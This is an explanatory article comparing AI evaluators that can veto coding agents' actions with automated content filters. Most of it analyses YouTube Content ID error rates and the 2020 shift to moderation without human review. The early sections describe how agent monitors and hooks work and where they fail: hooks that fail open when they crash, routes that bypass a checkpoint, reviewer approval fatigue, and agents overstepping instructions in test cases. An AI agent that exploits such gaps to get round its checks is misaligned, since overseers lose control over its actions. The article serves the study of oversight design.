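# Wrongful Removals by Automated Content Moderation and What They Predict for AI Evaluators with a Veto

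## What is an AI veto, and how is it like an automated content filter?

An AI veto is the authority of one AI system to reject what another AI system has produced or is about to do, without the authority to approve it. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a computer with little supervision. Users can attach a check that inspects each command before it runs and can stop the command but not authorise it. Social media platforms gave software a similar power to reject long before coding agents existed. Their automated filters can take posts down, and for years they have also removed posts that broke no law or platform rule. Those wrongful removals are a starting point for studying how an AI veto might go wrong.

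### A check that can only refuse

Anthropic calls such a check a hook, and its documentation uses a deletion command as an example. Suppose the agent tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code holds the command and passes its text to the hook, which in this case is a short script. The script finds "rm -rf" and returns a denial, so Claude Code cancels the command and gives the agent the reason. If the agent had asked to delete a single file, the script would have exited without output. According to the documentation, "The hook can deny the call, but staying silent doesn't approve it," so the command would still have gone through the ordinary permission checks. Those include rules that forbid certain commands, rules that require confirmation and, if nothing else settles the matter, a question to whoever runs the agent.

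An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the outputs or proposed actions of another. A script that searches for a string hardly qualifies, but a hook can instead use a Claude model, which reads the proposed command against a written instruction and returns yes or no. Anthropic suggests this for decisions that need judgment. A no cancels the command, while a yes does not override the rules that forbid commands or require confirmation, which Anthropic says apply whatever a hook returns. Some hooks can also return "allow", which skips the usual confirmation prompt. A hook is a veto in the strict sense only if it either denies a command or returns no decision.

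Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat approval and veto as separate powers over the same action in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a conceptual paper from a security company. In their account, an approved operation can still be refused, because approval is only one of several conditions. A veto holder controls one such condition, so its consent is necessary for the action but never sufficient.

Whether a veto works also depends on how the system around it is built. Wu and colleagues point out that a checkpoint constrains an action only if every route to the action runs through it. For instance, a Claude Code rule against writing to a secrets folder blocks the agent's own editing tools, but a script that the agent runs can still write to the files. The check itself can also break. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for AI agents, calls a system fail-closed if a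 broken check blocks the action and fail-open if it lets the action through. A Claude Code hook script that crashes usually fails open.

Several widely used AI evaluators can approve actions as well as block them, which gives them more authority than a veto. Claude Code's auto mode, as described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), sends the agent's riskier actions to a classifier and runs those that the classifier passes. Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent, can also approve or deny actions. Google's Chrome browser gives its evaluator this authority over only some actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that a separate "critic" model will "veto" any step by the browsing agent that does not serve the user's goal. Ordinary steps go ahead once the critic passes them, but the agent is also supposed to get the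 user's permission for purchases, payments and messages, so the critic has only a veto over those.

### Why withhold the power to approve?

The argument for reject-only authority starts from the idea that wrong approvals can do more harm than wrong rejections. A wrong approval may let an agent delete a database or publish a password, which nobody can undo, while a wrong rejection seems to cause only delay, because someone can look again or find another way. Adding a veto to an existing approval process also can only shrink the set of actions that go ahead. Even a mediocre evaluator therefore lets through no harm that the other approvers would have stopped, so long as they stay as careful as before.

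*ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of AI judges that screen the commands of security-testing agents, scores the judges on the basis that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A miss means the agent has carried out a violation, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate command to a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the consequence of a false alarm as "a single retry". GitHub, the code-hosting company, is similarly cautious about approval. Its AI reviewer, Copilot, gained the ability to approve proposed code changes in 2026, but this stays off unless an administrator turns it on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

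Alexander Hamilton used similar reasoning to defend the American president's veto in *Federalist 73*, published in 1788. He granted that the power to prevent bad laws includes the power to prevent good ones, but argued that losing a few good laws was acceptable in return for fewer bad ones and more stable legislation. He also expected presidents to use the veto timidly, since each use would pit them against a stronger legislature. Software faces no such deterrent, so how sparingly it uses a veto depends on its designers.

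Two assumptions carry most of the weight in this argument, and both are open to question.

An agent can sometimes continue after a reviewer rejects one of its actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Claude Code's auto mode also returns the reason for a denial so that the agent can try again, but after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and turns to a human. If no human is available, the process ends and the task is left unfinished. If the rejected action would have prevented harm, such as installing a security patch, the delay also does damage.

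The other assumption is that the remaining approvers stay careful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the size of the effect is hard to dismiss. If an evaluator passes items to a person who approves nearly everything, not vetoing an item is close to approving it in practice, even if only the person has the formal power to approve.

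### Filters, flags and removals

An automated content filter has much the same role as the hook. It compares each upload with a store of known material, or estimates from the words and images how likely a post is to break a rule. It can block or remove what it catches, but it cannot certify that the rest follows the rules. YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads to copyright owners' reference files, can block a video when it finds a match, but the absence of a match does not show that the uploader holds the rights. Users may still complain about a post that passes a filter, and a human moderator may still remove it.

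A post that passes a content filter is normally public at once, without anyone else's approval, while an agent's command that an AI evaluator allows may still have to pass several more checks.

A wrongful removal is the blocking, removal or claiming of material that broke neither the law nor the platform's rules. If a platform bans nudity and its filter removes a lawful nude photograph, the filter has applied the rule correctly, and anyone who objects is objecting to the rule. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent error is a false rejection, in which it rejects an acceptable output.

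Many systems flag items rather than reject them. A flagged item stays in place while it waits for a reviewer, whereas a removal takes effect without one. Copilot mostly flags. According to GitHub, by default it leaves comments on a code change but neither approves the change nor formally requests corrections. Claude Code's auto mode can both block and flag. Its classifier can refuse to let the agent hand part of a job to a helper agent, but when the helper reports back, the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

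The effect of a given error rate depends on whether the system flags posts for review or removes them, because a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time, while a mistaken removal harms the person who posted. Enough mistaken flags also wear reviewers out, which *ScopeJudge* calls approval fatigue.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes between a denial that stops an action beforehand and one that lets the action happen but withholds its result. Only the first can enforce a rule against an irreversible action. A platform that takes down a post after a day is in the second, weaker position because it cannot undo the views the post has already had.

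### Two kinds of error, and why rare violations make precision low

A filter can wrongly reject an acceptable item, or it can let a bad one through, which is a miss. Two common measures of wrongful rejections can give very different impressions of the same filter. The false positive rate is the share of all acceptable items that the filter rejects. Precision is the share of all rejected items that deserved rejection. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are bad, connects the two measures.

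Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are bad. It catches 95% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. That means it correctly rejects 9,500 of the 10,000 bad items and wrongly rejects 19,800 of the 990,000 good ones. Only 9,500 of its 29,300 rejections are correct, a precision of about 32%. Roughly two rejections in three are wrong, even though the filter passes 98% of the good items.

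Now let the same filter work on a stream in which 20% of the items are bad.

| | 1% of items bad | 20% of items bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Good items | 990,000 | 800,000 |
| Correct rejections | 9,500 | 190,000 |
| Wrongful rejections | 19,800 | 16,000 |
| Misses | 500 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 32% | 92% |

The filter itself has not changed. The wrongful rejections fall only slightly, because there are somewhat fewer good items to get wrong, while the correct ones grow twentyfold. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of bad items caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

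$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

With the rates above, precision reaches 50% when about 2% of the items are bad. Below that, most rejections are mistakes.

So a platform can report that its filter passes 98% of permitted posts while a critic reports that two in three of its removals were wrong, and both can be telling the truth. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. At the 1% base rate, this filter decides about 98% of items correctly, but a filter that rejected nothing would score 99%.

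A base rate of bad actions near 1% is realistic for at least some AI evaluators. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions that reached it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught about 90% of synthetic cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. If it did as well on real traffic and all seven denials were correct, about eight of the 720 actions were bad, or 1.1%. If some denials were mistaken, the true figure was lower.

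Most filters that estimate a probability act only above a threshold, the estimated probability of a violation at which the filter steps in. A lower threshold catches more bad items and rejects more good ones. Auto mode gets a similar effect by instruction. Its first stage is a quick filter with orders to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has caught. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages in place, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

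At those rates, in the million-item example with 1% bad, the first stage alone would reject about 84,000 good items, for a precision of 10%. Using both stages would reduce that to about 4,000 and raise precision to 68%, but the number of bad items missed would rise from 660 to 1,700.

Wrongful rejections also add up when several evaluators can veto the same item. In Claude Code, the most restrictive hook decision applies, so one denial blocks the command. If three checks each wrongly rejected 2% of good commands and their errors were independent, together they would reject nearly 6% of them.

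Three parts of the content moderation record are most relevant to these quantities. The first is YouTube's published counts of Content ID claims and the disputes against them, which cover one filter at enormous scale. The second is the period in 2020 when large platforms removed posts without the usual human review, which is about as close as the record comes to a test of software acting alone. The third is research on the posts of marginalised groups, which examines whose posts are wrongly removed, something an average error rate doesn't show.

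## How often does YouTube's Content ID claim videos it should leave alone?

Neither of the two best available figures gives the overall rate of wrong claims. By YouTube's own count, uploaders got about 0.35% of Content ID claims reversed in 2025. Researchers who uploaded several thousand test videos found that Content ID wrongly claimed 45% of them. Both figures may be accurate, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of test videos.

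In this section, a claim is wrongful if copyright law did not require the uploader to get the claimant's permission to use the material, regardless of YouTube's rules.

### From reference file to claim

Copyright owners send YouTube copies of their works, called reference files, along with each work's title and a record of who owns which rights in it. Content ID turns each file into a fingerprint, a compact digital summary of its sound or pictures, and compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints. Recordings and compositions have separate entries because different companies often own them. Content ID can also match a melody, so someone who sings a cover version at home may get a claim from the song's publisher even though the video contains nobody else's recording.

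Some uploaders try to avoid a match by mirroring the picture or shifting the pitch of the sound. YouTube keeps adjusting the matcher to catch these altered copies, but acknowledges that making it too broad would also catch works that are merely similar. Setting a match threshold involves the same trade-off.

When the software finds a match, it makes a claim in the owner's name and applies a policy that the owner chose in advance. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the policy can block the video, monetise it (run advertisements and pay the owner, who sometimes shares the money with the uploader) or track how many people watch. An owner can set different policies for different countries. Usually nobody looks at the video first, but if a match is uncertain, the potential claim goes into a queue for a person to check. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* also requires manual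 review for music libraries that sell licences in bulk, since an uploader may well have paid for the track.

Since March 2021, YouTube has also warned uploaders of likely Content ID claims before they publish. Uploaders can dispute the claim at that point or cut the material. If they cut a lawful clip, the loss doesn't appear in dispute counts.

YouTube limits access to Content ID to organisations such as film studios, record labels and the societies that collect royalties for musicians. Smaller owners can use service providers that manage rights for them. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access, and the 4,454 that used it made an average of about 560,000 claims each, far more than most of them could check by hand.

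### The claimant judges the first dispute

An uploader can dispute a claim, and the claimant decides whether the dispute is justified. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* gives the claimant 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to take the video down. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses. YouTube says it does not judge disputes itself because it does not know who has licensed what. It also says it cannot determine whether a video qualifies for an exception such as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

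If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal. The claimant judges the appeal too, but this time must either let the claim go or file a copyright removal request, a formal legal demand, within seven days. A valid request takes the video off YouTube and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader with enough strikes can lose the account. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, if a claim has blocked a video, the uploader may be able to skip the dispute and start with the appeal, which shortens the wait but means a strike could come sooner.

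The uploader's last resort within YouTube is a counter-notification, a legal request to put the video back. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, the uploader must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. YouTube forwards it to the claimant, normally with the uploader's name and address. The claimant must then show evidence of legal action within ten US business days, or YouTube restores the video.

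| Stage | Who files it | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Uploader | Claimant | 30 days, after which the claim lapses |
| Appeal | Uploader | Claimant | 7 days, after which the claim lapses |
| Removal request | Claimant | YouTube, but only on whether the request is valid | Takes effect at once or after 7 days, as the claimant prefers |
| Counter-notification | Uploader | YouTube, on whether it is complete and explains the uploader's rights; then a court, if the claimant sues | 10 US business days, after which the video returns |

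A claimant can reject a dispute with almost no effort, but must go to court to defeat a counter-notification. Counter-notification is the last stage of the process and the only one that can put the question of ownership before an independent judge. Of 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 10,698 reached that stage, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Uploaders can also lose money by waiting to dispute a claim. Under YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes within five days, YouTube holds all the advertising revenue since the claim began and later pays it to whoever wins. If the uploader disputes later, YouTube holds only the revenue earned from the date of the dispute, and the claimant keeps the earlier revenue even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

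### What the 2025 figures count

YouTube publishes these numbers in a transparency report. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest ones: 2,502,941,368 claims, of which uploaders disputed 12,840,608, or 0.51%. Of the disputes, 67.42% ended in the uploader's favour. Therefore

$$12{,}840{,}608 \times 0.6742 \approx 8.66 \text{ million}, \qquad \frac{8.66 \text{ million}}{2{,}502.9 \text{ million}} \approx 0.35\%$$

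or about one claim in 290. Successful appeals would raise this only slightly. In the second half of 2023, for which YouTube gives a full breakdown, uploaders won 2,775,188 disputes and only 97,175 appeals.

The dispute rate was about the same in the first half of 2021, the earliest period for which YouTube published figures. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, noted that uploaders had disputed 3.7 million claims and won 60% of the disputes. He concluded that Content ID had taken at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in six months. He thought the real number was probably much higher, because research on takedown systems suggests that few people complain when their lawful uploads are removed.

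Keller is probably right that the true number is higher, but 2.2 million is not strictly a minimum. In YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), a claim is "resolved in favor of the uploader" if the claimant either released it or let it expire, and YouTube's published figures combine the two. A claimant who misses the 30-day deadline may have had a valid claim but no staff to defend it, and one who releases a claim may have decided it wasn't worth arguing over. Some of the 8.7 million claims reversed in 2025 were surely correct.

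Errors in the other direction could be much larger. About 4.2 million disputes failed in 2025, each rejected by a party with an interest in the result. Uploaders who went on to appeal won 75% of the time, which suggests that claimants reject many disputes over claims they are unwilling to back with a formal legal demand. But the 75% rate shouldn't be applied to all 4.2 million, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who give up. Most uploaders do give up. In the second half of 2023, about 94% of failed disputes went no further.

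Nobody disputed the other 2.49 billion claims. Most are probably correct, since many people upload other people's music. But if 1% were wrong, that would add about 25 million wrongful claims, nearly three times the number reversed. Some uploaders may leave a wrongful claim undisputed because they don't know they can dispute it or because they fear a strike, and the published figures don't distinguish them from uploaders who accept that the claim is right.

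The 0.35% is the share of claims, not videos, that someone contested successfully; one video can attract several claims from different owners. It is closer to the share of claims that are wrong (100% minus the precision) than to a false positive rate, but it leaves out wrong claims that nobody contested successfully. Calculating a false positive rate would require the number of acceptable uploads that Content ID scanned and did not claim, which the published counts omit.

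### Most claims are not vetoes

Rightsholders chose to monetise over 90% of claims in 2025. A monetised video normally stays up, so the claim takes money from the uploader but doesn't stop anyone from watching. Only a block resembles an AI evaluator's veto. The remaining claims, fewer than 250 million, include both blocks and claims that only track viewing, so the number of blocks was lower still.

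The 0.35% dispute rate does not show how often blocks in particular are wrong. It is an average dominated by monetised claims, and it may understate how often uploaders dispute blocks. Someone who never earned anything from a video loses little when someone else runs advertisements on it, but loses the whole audience when it is blocked, and so has more reason to object.

YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that any active claim on a Short (a vertical video) between one and three minutes long blocks the video, even if the copyright owner asked only for advertising revenue.

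Claimants also have a financial reason to claim widely. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. A claimant that monetises a borderline video earns income if the claim stands and usually loses only that income if the claim fails, although YouTube can withdraw Content ID access from owners who repeatedly make erroneous claims.

### Are people worse than the software?

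Some rightsholders can also manually claim videos that the matcher missed. These claims made up 0.31% of copyright actions in 2024, or about 6.9 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, compared with 0.54% of automated ones. YouTube reported the same pattern for 2023 and attributes the lower dispute rate for automated claims to years of tuning the matcher.

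Another explanation is that people handle harder cases. Manual claims exist for videos that the software did not catch, some of which use a work only briefly. A few seconds of a song in a review is hard to match, and easier to defend as fair use than a complete copy. The comparison therefore does not show that people would do worse than the software on the same videos. In total, automated claims led to nearly 12 million disputes in 2024, compared with roughly 78,000 for manual claims.

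*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) analysed 135 videos in which YouTubers objected to copyright enforcement. The YouTubers criticised abuse of manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, although Content ID made about 98% of all claims at the time. This is probably partly because a formal removal request can bring a strike and endanger a channel, while an ordinary Content ID claim does not. The sample includes only people angry enough to make a video, so it cannot show how common either problem is.

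### What happened when researchers uploaded test videos

Dispute figures depend on someone noticing an error and objecting. An audit avoids this problem because the auditors work out beforehand how each video they upload should be treated. In *Out of Tune*, summarised in a 2025 abstract, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos covering different types of copyrighted work and recorded which ones Content ID claimed.

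They report that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate of 45%, for flagging videos it should have left alone, and an under-enforcement rate of 45%, for missing videos it should have flagged. The natural reading is that the first figure is the share of test videos deserving no claim that Content ID flagged anyway, which is a false positive rate, and that the second is a miss rate.

The 45% and 0.35% figures can both describe the same system because they measure different things. The audit's 45% is the share of acceptable videos that received a claim, while YouTube's 0.35% is the share of claims that uploaders got reversed. The samples also differ. Most acceptable uploads to YouTube, such as a recording of a family picnic, contain nothing that could match a reference file, but a set of videos built to test accuracy across copyrighted works has to contain material that could.

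Suppose, for illustration, that the 45% rate holds for every acceptable upload containing matchable material, that each wrongly claimed video gets one claim, and that all 8.7 million reversals in 2025 corrected real errors. The number of wrongful claims, and therefore the share reversed, would still depend on how many such uploads there were, which is unknown.

| Acceptable uploads with matchable material | Wrong claims | Wrong claims as a share of all claims | Share of wrong claims reversed |
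|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 9 million | 0.4% | 96% |
| 200 million | 90 million | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 450 million | 18% | 2% |

All three rows are consistent with both YouTube's figures and the audit. They range from the first, where Content ID's precision is above 99% and the dispute process corrects nearly every mistake, to the last, where precision is 82% and the process corrects hardly any. The first row seems too optimistic, because it requires almost everyone with a wrong claim to dispute it and win, but we cannot tell from the figures which of the other two is closer to the truth.

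The audit is useful because it doesn't rely on uploaders to complain or on claimants to judge themselves. But its 45% rate can't be generalized to YouTube as a whole, because the researchers chose the videos and a different mix of works would have given a different rate. The rate also depends on the researchers' judgment of which videos deserved a claim, and copyright questions often have no certain answer until a court decides.

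Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced and attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's policy on who may use Content ID. They blame the over-enforcement on copyright trolls, who make money from copyright claims that have no good basis. Major labels used the system more effectively than independent labels, so their music was better protected. That would also explain some of the misses, since Content ID cannot match a work whose owner has never supplied a reference file.

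YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID to prevent abuse. Anyone can request a removal through its public webform, and in 2025 its reviewers judged that more than 6% of those requests likely involved false assertions of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. This is good evidence that open access attracts false claims, but weaker evidence about Content ID itself, because it concerns removal requests rather than automatic claims, most of which no one reviews. The restrictions may keep out many trolls while still letting a few in and leaving smaller copyright owners unprotected.

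### A correct match with the wrong owner

A match shows only that two files contain the same material. Content ID relies on the ownership record to determine whether the company that supplied the reference file owns that material. If the record is wrong, even a perfectly accurate matcher will make wrongful claims.

In August 2012, about an hour after its Curiosity rover landed on Mars, NASA posted a 13-minute excerpt of its own broadcast on its YouTube channel. Vice reported at the time that the video was gone ten minutes later, replaced by a notice that Scripps Local News had blocked it on copyright grounds. NASA's footage had no copyright in the United States because it was a work of the US government. But Scripps, an American broadcaster, had used the footage in its news coverage and uploaded that coverage. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes how Content ID then searched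 YouTube for matches and found NASA's original.

The video was back within hours, and Scripps apologised for what it called a mistake. Bob Jacobs, a NASA spokesman, told Vice that such claims arrived about once a month. Scripps had also claimed a NASA video of a Space Shuttle that April. According to YouTube's account of the case, the claims affected every other news channel and creator using the same footage.

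This error came from the data behind the match. The footage really was the same, so a higher matching threshold, which reduces mistaken matches, would not have prevented it. An AI evaluator could fail in the same way if it read a proposed command correctly but checked it against an outdated list of what the agent may do.

Television programmes are a common source of such errors because they contain so much of other people's work. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) reports that after Jimmy Fallon's talk show featured the video game *Beat Saber*, Content ID treated the game footage as the show's property and claimed videos of the game. The game's developers wanted players to post such videos and had turned off Content ID for the music involved, but that setting had no effect on the show's reference file.

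YouTube requires copyright owners to have exclusive rights to everything in a Content ID reference file, which excludes public domain footage, freely licensed work and clips used under fair use. Owners must also leave out generic material such as sound effects, and may not submit compilations as a single file. Under the rules, owners are responsible for avoiding wrong claims. YouTube uses software and staff to look for suspicious files, then asks the owner to cut the offending segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the owner doesn't reply, YouTube removes the file.

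When YouTube removes a reference file or a segment of one, it releases every claim based on it. YouTube estimates that one bad file can affect thousands of videos, so a single correction can undo thousands of wrong claims. Most of those would not count as successful disputes, which is another reason the 0.35% figure may be too low. The errors are also far from independent, so a low average rate can include a day when everyone who posts a particular piece of news footage gets a wrong claim.

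An ownership record can also be right in one country and wrong in another, or go out of date. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor who was putting old recordings online for students, posted a video about the project with some of the music in the background and received a claim within three minutes. The recording, first published in 1962, was in the public domain under German law, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*. Kaiser disputed the claim and quickly won. He then opened a test account for more copyright-free recordings and received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

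Many of his later disputes also succeeded. He had meant to release the videos under a free licence so that other teachers could reuse them, but Techdirt's *How The EU May Be About To Kill The Public Domain* (2018) quotes him as saying that YouTube did not restore that licence after he won. YouTube still counts disputes like his as successes in its statistics.

The 1928 Mickey Mouse cartoon *Steamboat Willie* entered the American public domain on 1 January 2024. Three days later the voice actor Brock Baker posted a version with his own soundtrack, and Disney's claim blocked it in some countries and stopped other websites from embedding it. Disney released the claim after Baker disputed it, Mashable reported. The claim was out of date in the United States, but the cartoon's copyright status was less certain elsewhere. Techdirt noted that a German court had relied on an 1892 treaty with the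 United States in deciding that the American expiry date did not determine copyright in Germany. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID fails to account for regional differences in copyright protection.

Fair use is harder still to judge, because it depends on the purpose of the video and how much of the work it uses, neither of which appears in a fingerprint. Even if a complete and current ownership record shows that the claimant owns a song, and the matcher identifies it correctly, the uploader may have the right to play an excerpt. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) observes that filters such as Content ID are supposed to allow for fair use but often fail to do so.

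Weinberg (2020) describes one such case from a technology law centre at New York University. The centre believed its video was fair use, but even its lawyers could not work out what a failed challenge would do to its YouTube account. It contacted YouTube through private channels and never got a clear answer about the strike rules, but some weeks later it learned that the claims were gone. Weinberg argues that most uploaders have no such contacts and would have had to decide whether to risk their accounts by disputing the claims.

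## What happened in 2020 when software removed posts without human review?

In March 2020 the large platforms sent most content reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software do part of the reviewers' work. Between April and June, YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos as in the previous three months and reinstated four times as many after appeals. Facebook and Instagram removed more posts in some categories and far fewer in others. They mostly stopped hearing appeals, which makes their mistakes harder to count.

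Scott and Kayali (2020), writing in Politico, called the use of software to remove posts without human review an "impromptu experiment". It shows what happens when platforms stop having people check removals, but it had no control group, and the platforms changed several other things at the same time. In this section, a removal is wrongful if the post broke none of the platform's own rules.

### Who decided before March 2020, and who decided afterwards

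YouTube enforces its Community Guidelines, which cover matters such as nudity, violence and spam, separately from copyright. Software scans each video when someone tries to publish it and flags those that may break a rule. Normally a human reviewer then decides whether to remove the flagged video, restrict it (to adults, for example) or leave it alone. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the software acts without review when its confidence is very high, removing spam and new copies of videos that reviewers have already found to break the rules.

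In March 2020 YouTube announced that its systems would start removing more videos without human review. It warned uploaders that they might lose videos that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer.

YouTube explained its reasoning that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With few reviewers available, it chose to "cast a wider net", knowing that some permitted videos would be removed. Limiting enforcement to what the reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos online. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Besides abuse, child safety included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might put a child in danger.

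YouTube removed human review from many decisions and, in some areas, also lowered the threshold at which the software acted. The figures combine the effects of both changes, so they don't show what the software would have done without human review at its usual threshold.

Facebook, which also owns Instagram, began sending its contract reviewers home in the same week. In a press call on 18 March, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that reviewing posts about suicide for hours is distressing, and that the company could not make sure contractors at home took breaks and got mental health support (transcript in Facebook, 2020). He also cited privacy concerns. Facebook therefore moved the most sensitive work to its own full-time employees and relied more on software for the rest. On 19 March, it said in its *coronavirus updates* that it expected to make more mistakes and would never get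 to some of the posts that users reported.

The 2020 figures come from a period when both companies sharply cut human review but did not end it. In late April Facebook announced that a small number of reviewers would return to its offices over the following weeks, and by August many others were working from home.

### YouTube removed more, and lost more appeals

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives YouTube's counts for the quarters before and after the change. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

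| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals, about the same share as before, but they won twice as often. YouTube also issued fewer penalties, so wrongful removals harmed uploaders less and gave them less reason to appeal. Without that change, the appeal rate might have risen.

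The average for the second quarter mixes removals YouTube would have made anyway with those the new approach added. If the first-quarter figures had repeated (6.1 million removals, 166,000 appeals and 41,000 reinstatements), the new approach would have added 5.3 million removals, about 159,000 appeals and 120,000 reinstatements. On that assumption, uploaders won about 75% of the additional appeals, and YouTube reinstated about 2.3% of the additional videos it removed.

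Much of the increase came in violent extremism and child safety, the two areas where YouTube had chosen to accept more mistakes. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at about 3.8 million videos. YouTube says that removals of videos its systems suspected in these two areas more than tripled. If the combined total for the two published categories, about 4.7 million, also more than tripled, they accounted for at least 3.1 million of the additional removals, or roughly 60%.

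YouTube did not say how many of the 11.4 million videos a person had looked at before removal. Its software was the first to detect 10,849,634 of them, or 95%, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). That figure includes every video the software flagged first, whether or not a person then reviewed it. Even in a normal quarter, software finds most of the videos that reviewers remove.

### What happens when a flag becomes a removal

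YouTube's August post also mentions that each quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Though vague, this may be the episode's most useful number because it reflects the software's mistakes before anyone corrects them.

Suppose that in an ordinary quarter reviewers uphold 6 million of the software's flags and clear 3 million, which gives the flags a precision of 67%. If YouTube removed every flagged video without changing the software, the precision would stay the same, but YouTube would take down 3 million permitted videos a quarter.

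The 3 million figure is invented, since YouTube says only "millions". YouTube also didn't remove every flagged video in 2020, because it still had some reviewers and could hold back the flags it trusted least. But even 1 million wrongful removals would be more than six times the 161,000 videos YouTube restored after appeals. As with Content ID disputes, the number of successful challenges is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

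Software that alerts a person is often tuned on the assumption that the person will discard its bad alerts. YouTube's reviewers did this at enormous scale, and their decisions also served as training data that made the software more accurate. If a developer took an AI evaluator that asks a human about doubtful commands and set it to deny them instead, it too would lose the human who discards its bad alerts.

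### How much of YouTube's increase was due to the change?

The first quarter of 2020 makes a flattering baseline for anyone who wants to show a large jump. WARC, a marketing research company, noted that its 6.1 million removals were about two million below normal. YouTube had removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). Compared with the same season a year earlier, then, removals rose by about 27%, whereas the quarterly comparison gives 87%. (YouTube's own description, "more than double", is too high on either basis.)

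People also changed what they posted during lockdown. If uploads rose, removals would have risen even with the same software and reviewers. Google's FAQs say that changes in the number of users and outside events affect the quarterly counts.

New rules on COVID-19 misinformation probably explain very little of YouTube's increase. *Covid-related misinformation on YouTube* (2020), a memo from the University of Oxford, looked for videos about the virus that had circulated on social media and that YouTube later removed for false information. It found 8,105 between October 2019 and June 2020, equal to less than 0.1% of the number of videos YouTube removed in the second quarter alone. The memo would have missed videos that nobody shared on social media, but those would matter much only if there were hundreds of times as many of them.

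These problems affect the number of removals more than the success rate of appeals. Extra uploads, for example, would not by themselves double that rate. Its rise from 25% to 50% is therefore better evidence of lower accuracy than the rise in removals, although it has weaknesses too.

One problem with comparing the two quarters is that Google's *Transparency Report* counts appeals and reinstatements in the quarter in which they happen, even if the removal came earlier. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so some reinstatements counted in the second quarter reverse removals from March, and some wrongful removals from June are not counted as reinstatements until the third quarter. The first quarter also includes about two weeks of removals without human review, which would make the difference between the quarters look smaller than it was.

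The other possible explanation is that different people appealed. With fewer penalties at stake, uploaders with doubtful cases had less to gain from appealing, and a higher proportion of strong cases would raise the success rate even if the software had made no more mistakes. This probably doesn't explain the whole doubling, because the appeal rate did not fall.

Comparisons with 2019 are less reliable. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported that YouTube reinstated 23,471 videos from 108,779 appeals in the last quarter of 2019, a success rate of 22%. But in June 2020 Google changed how it counted appeals and revised the data for that quarter.

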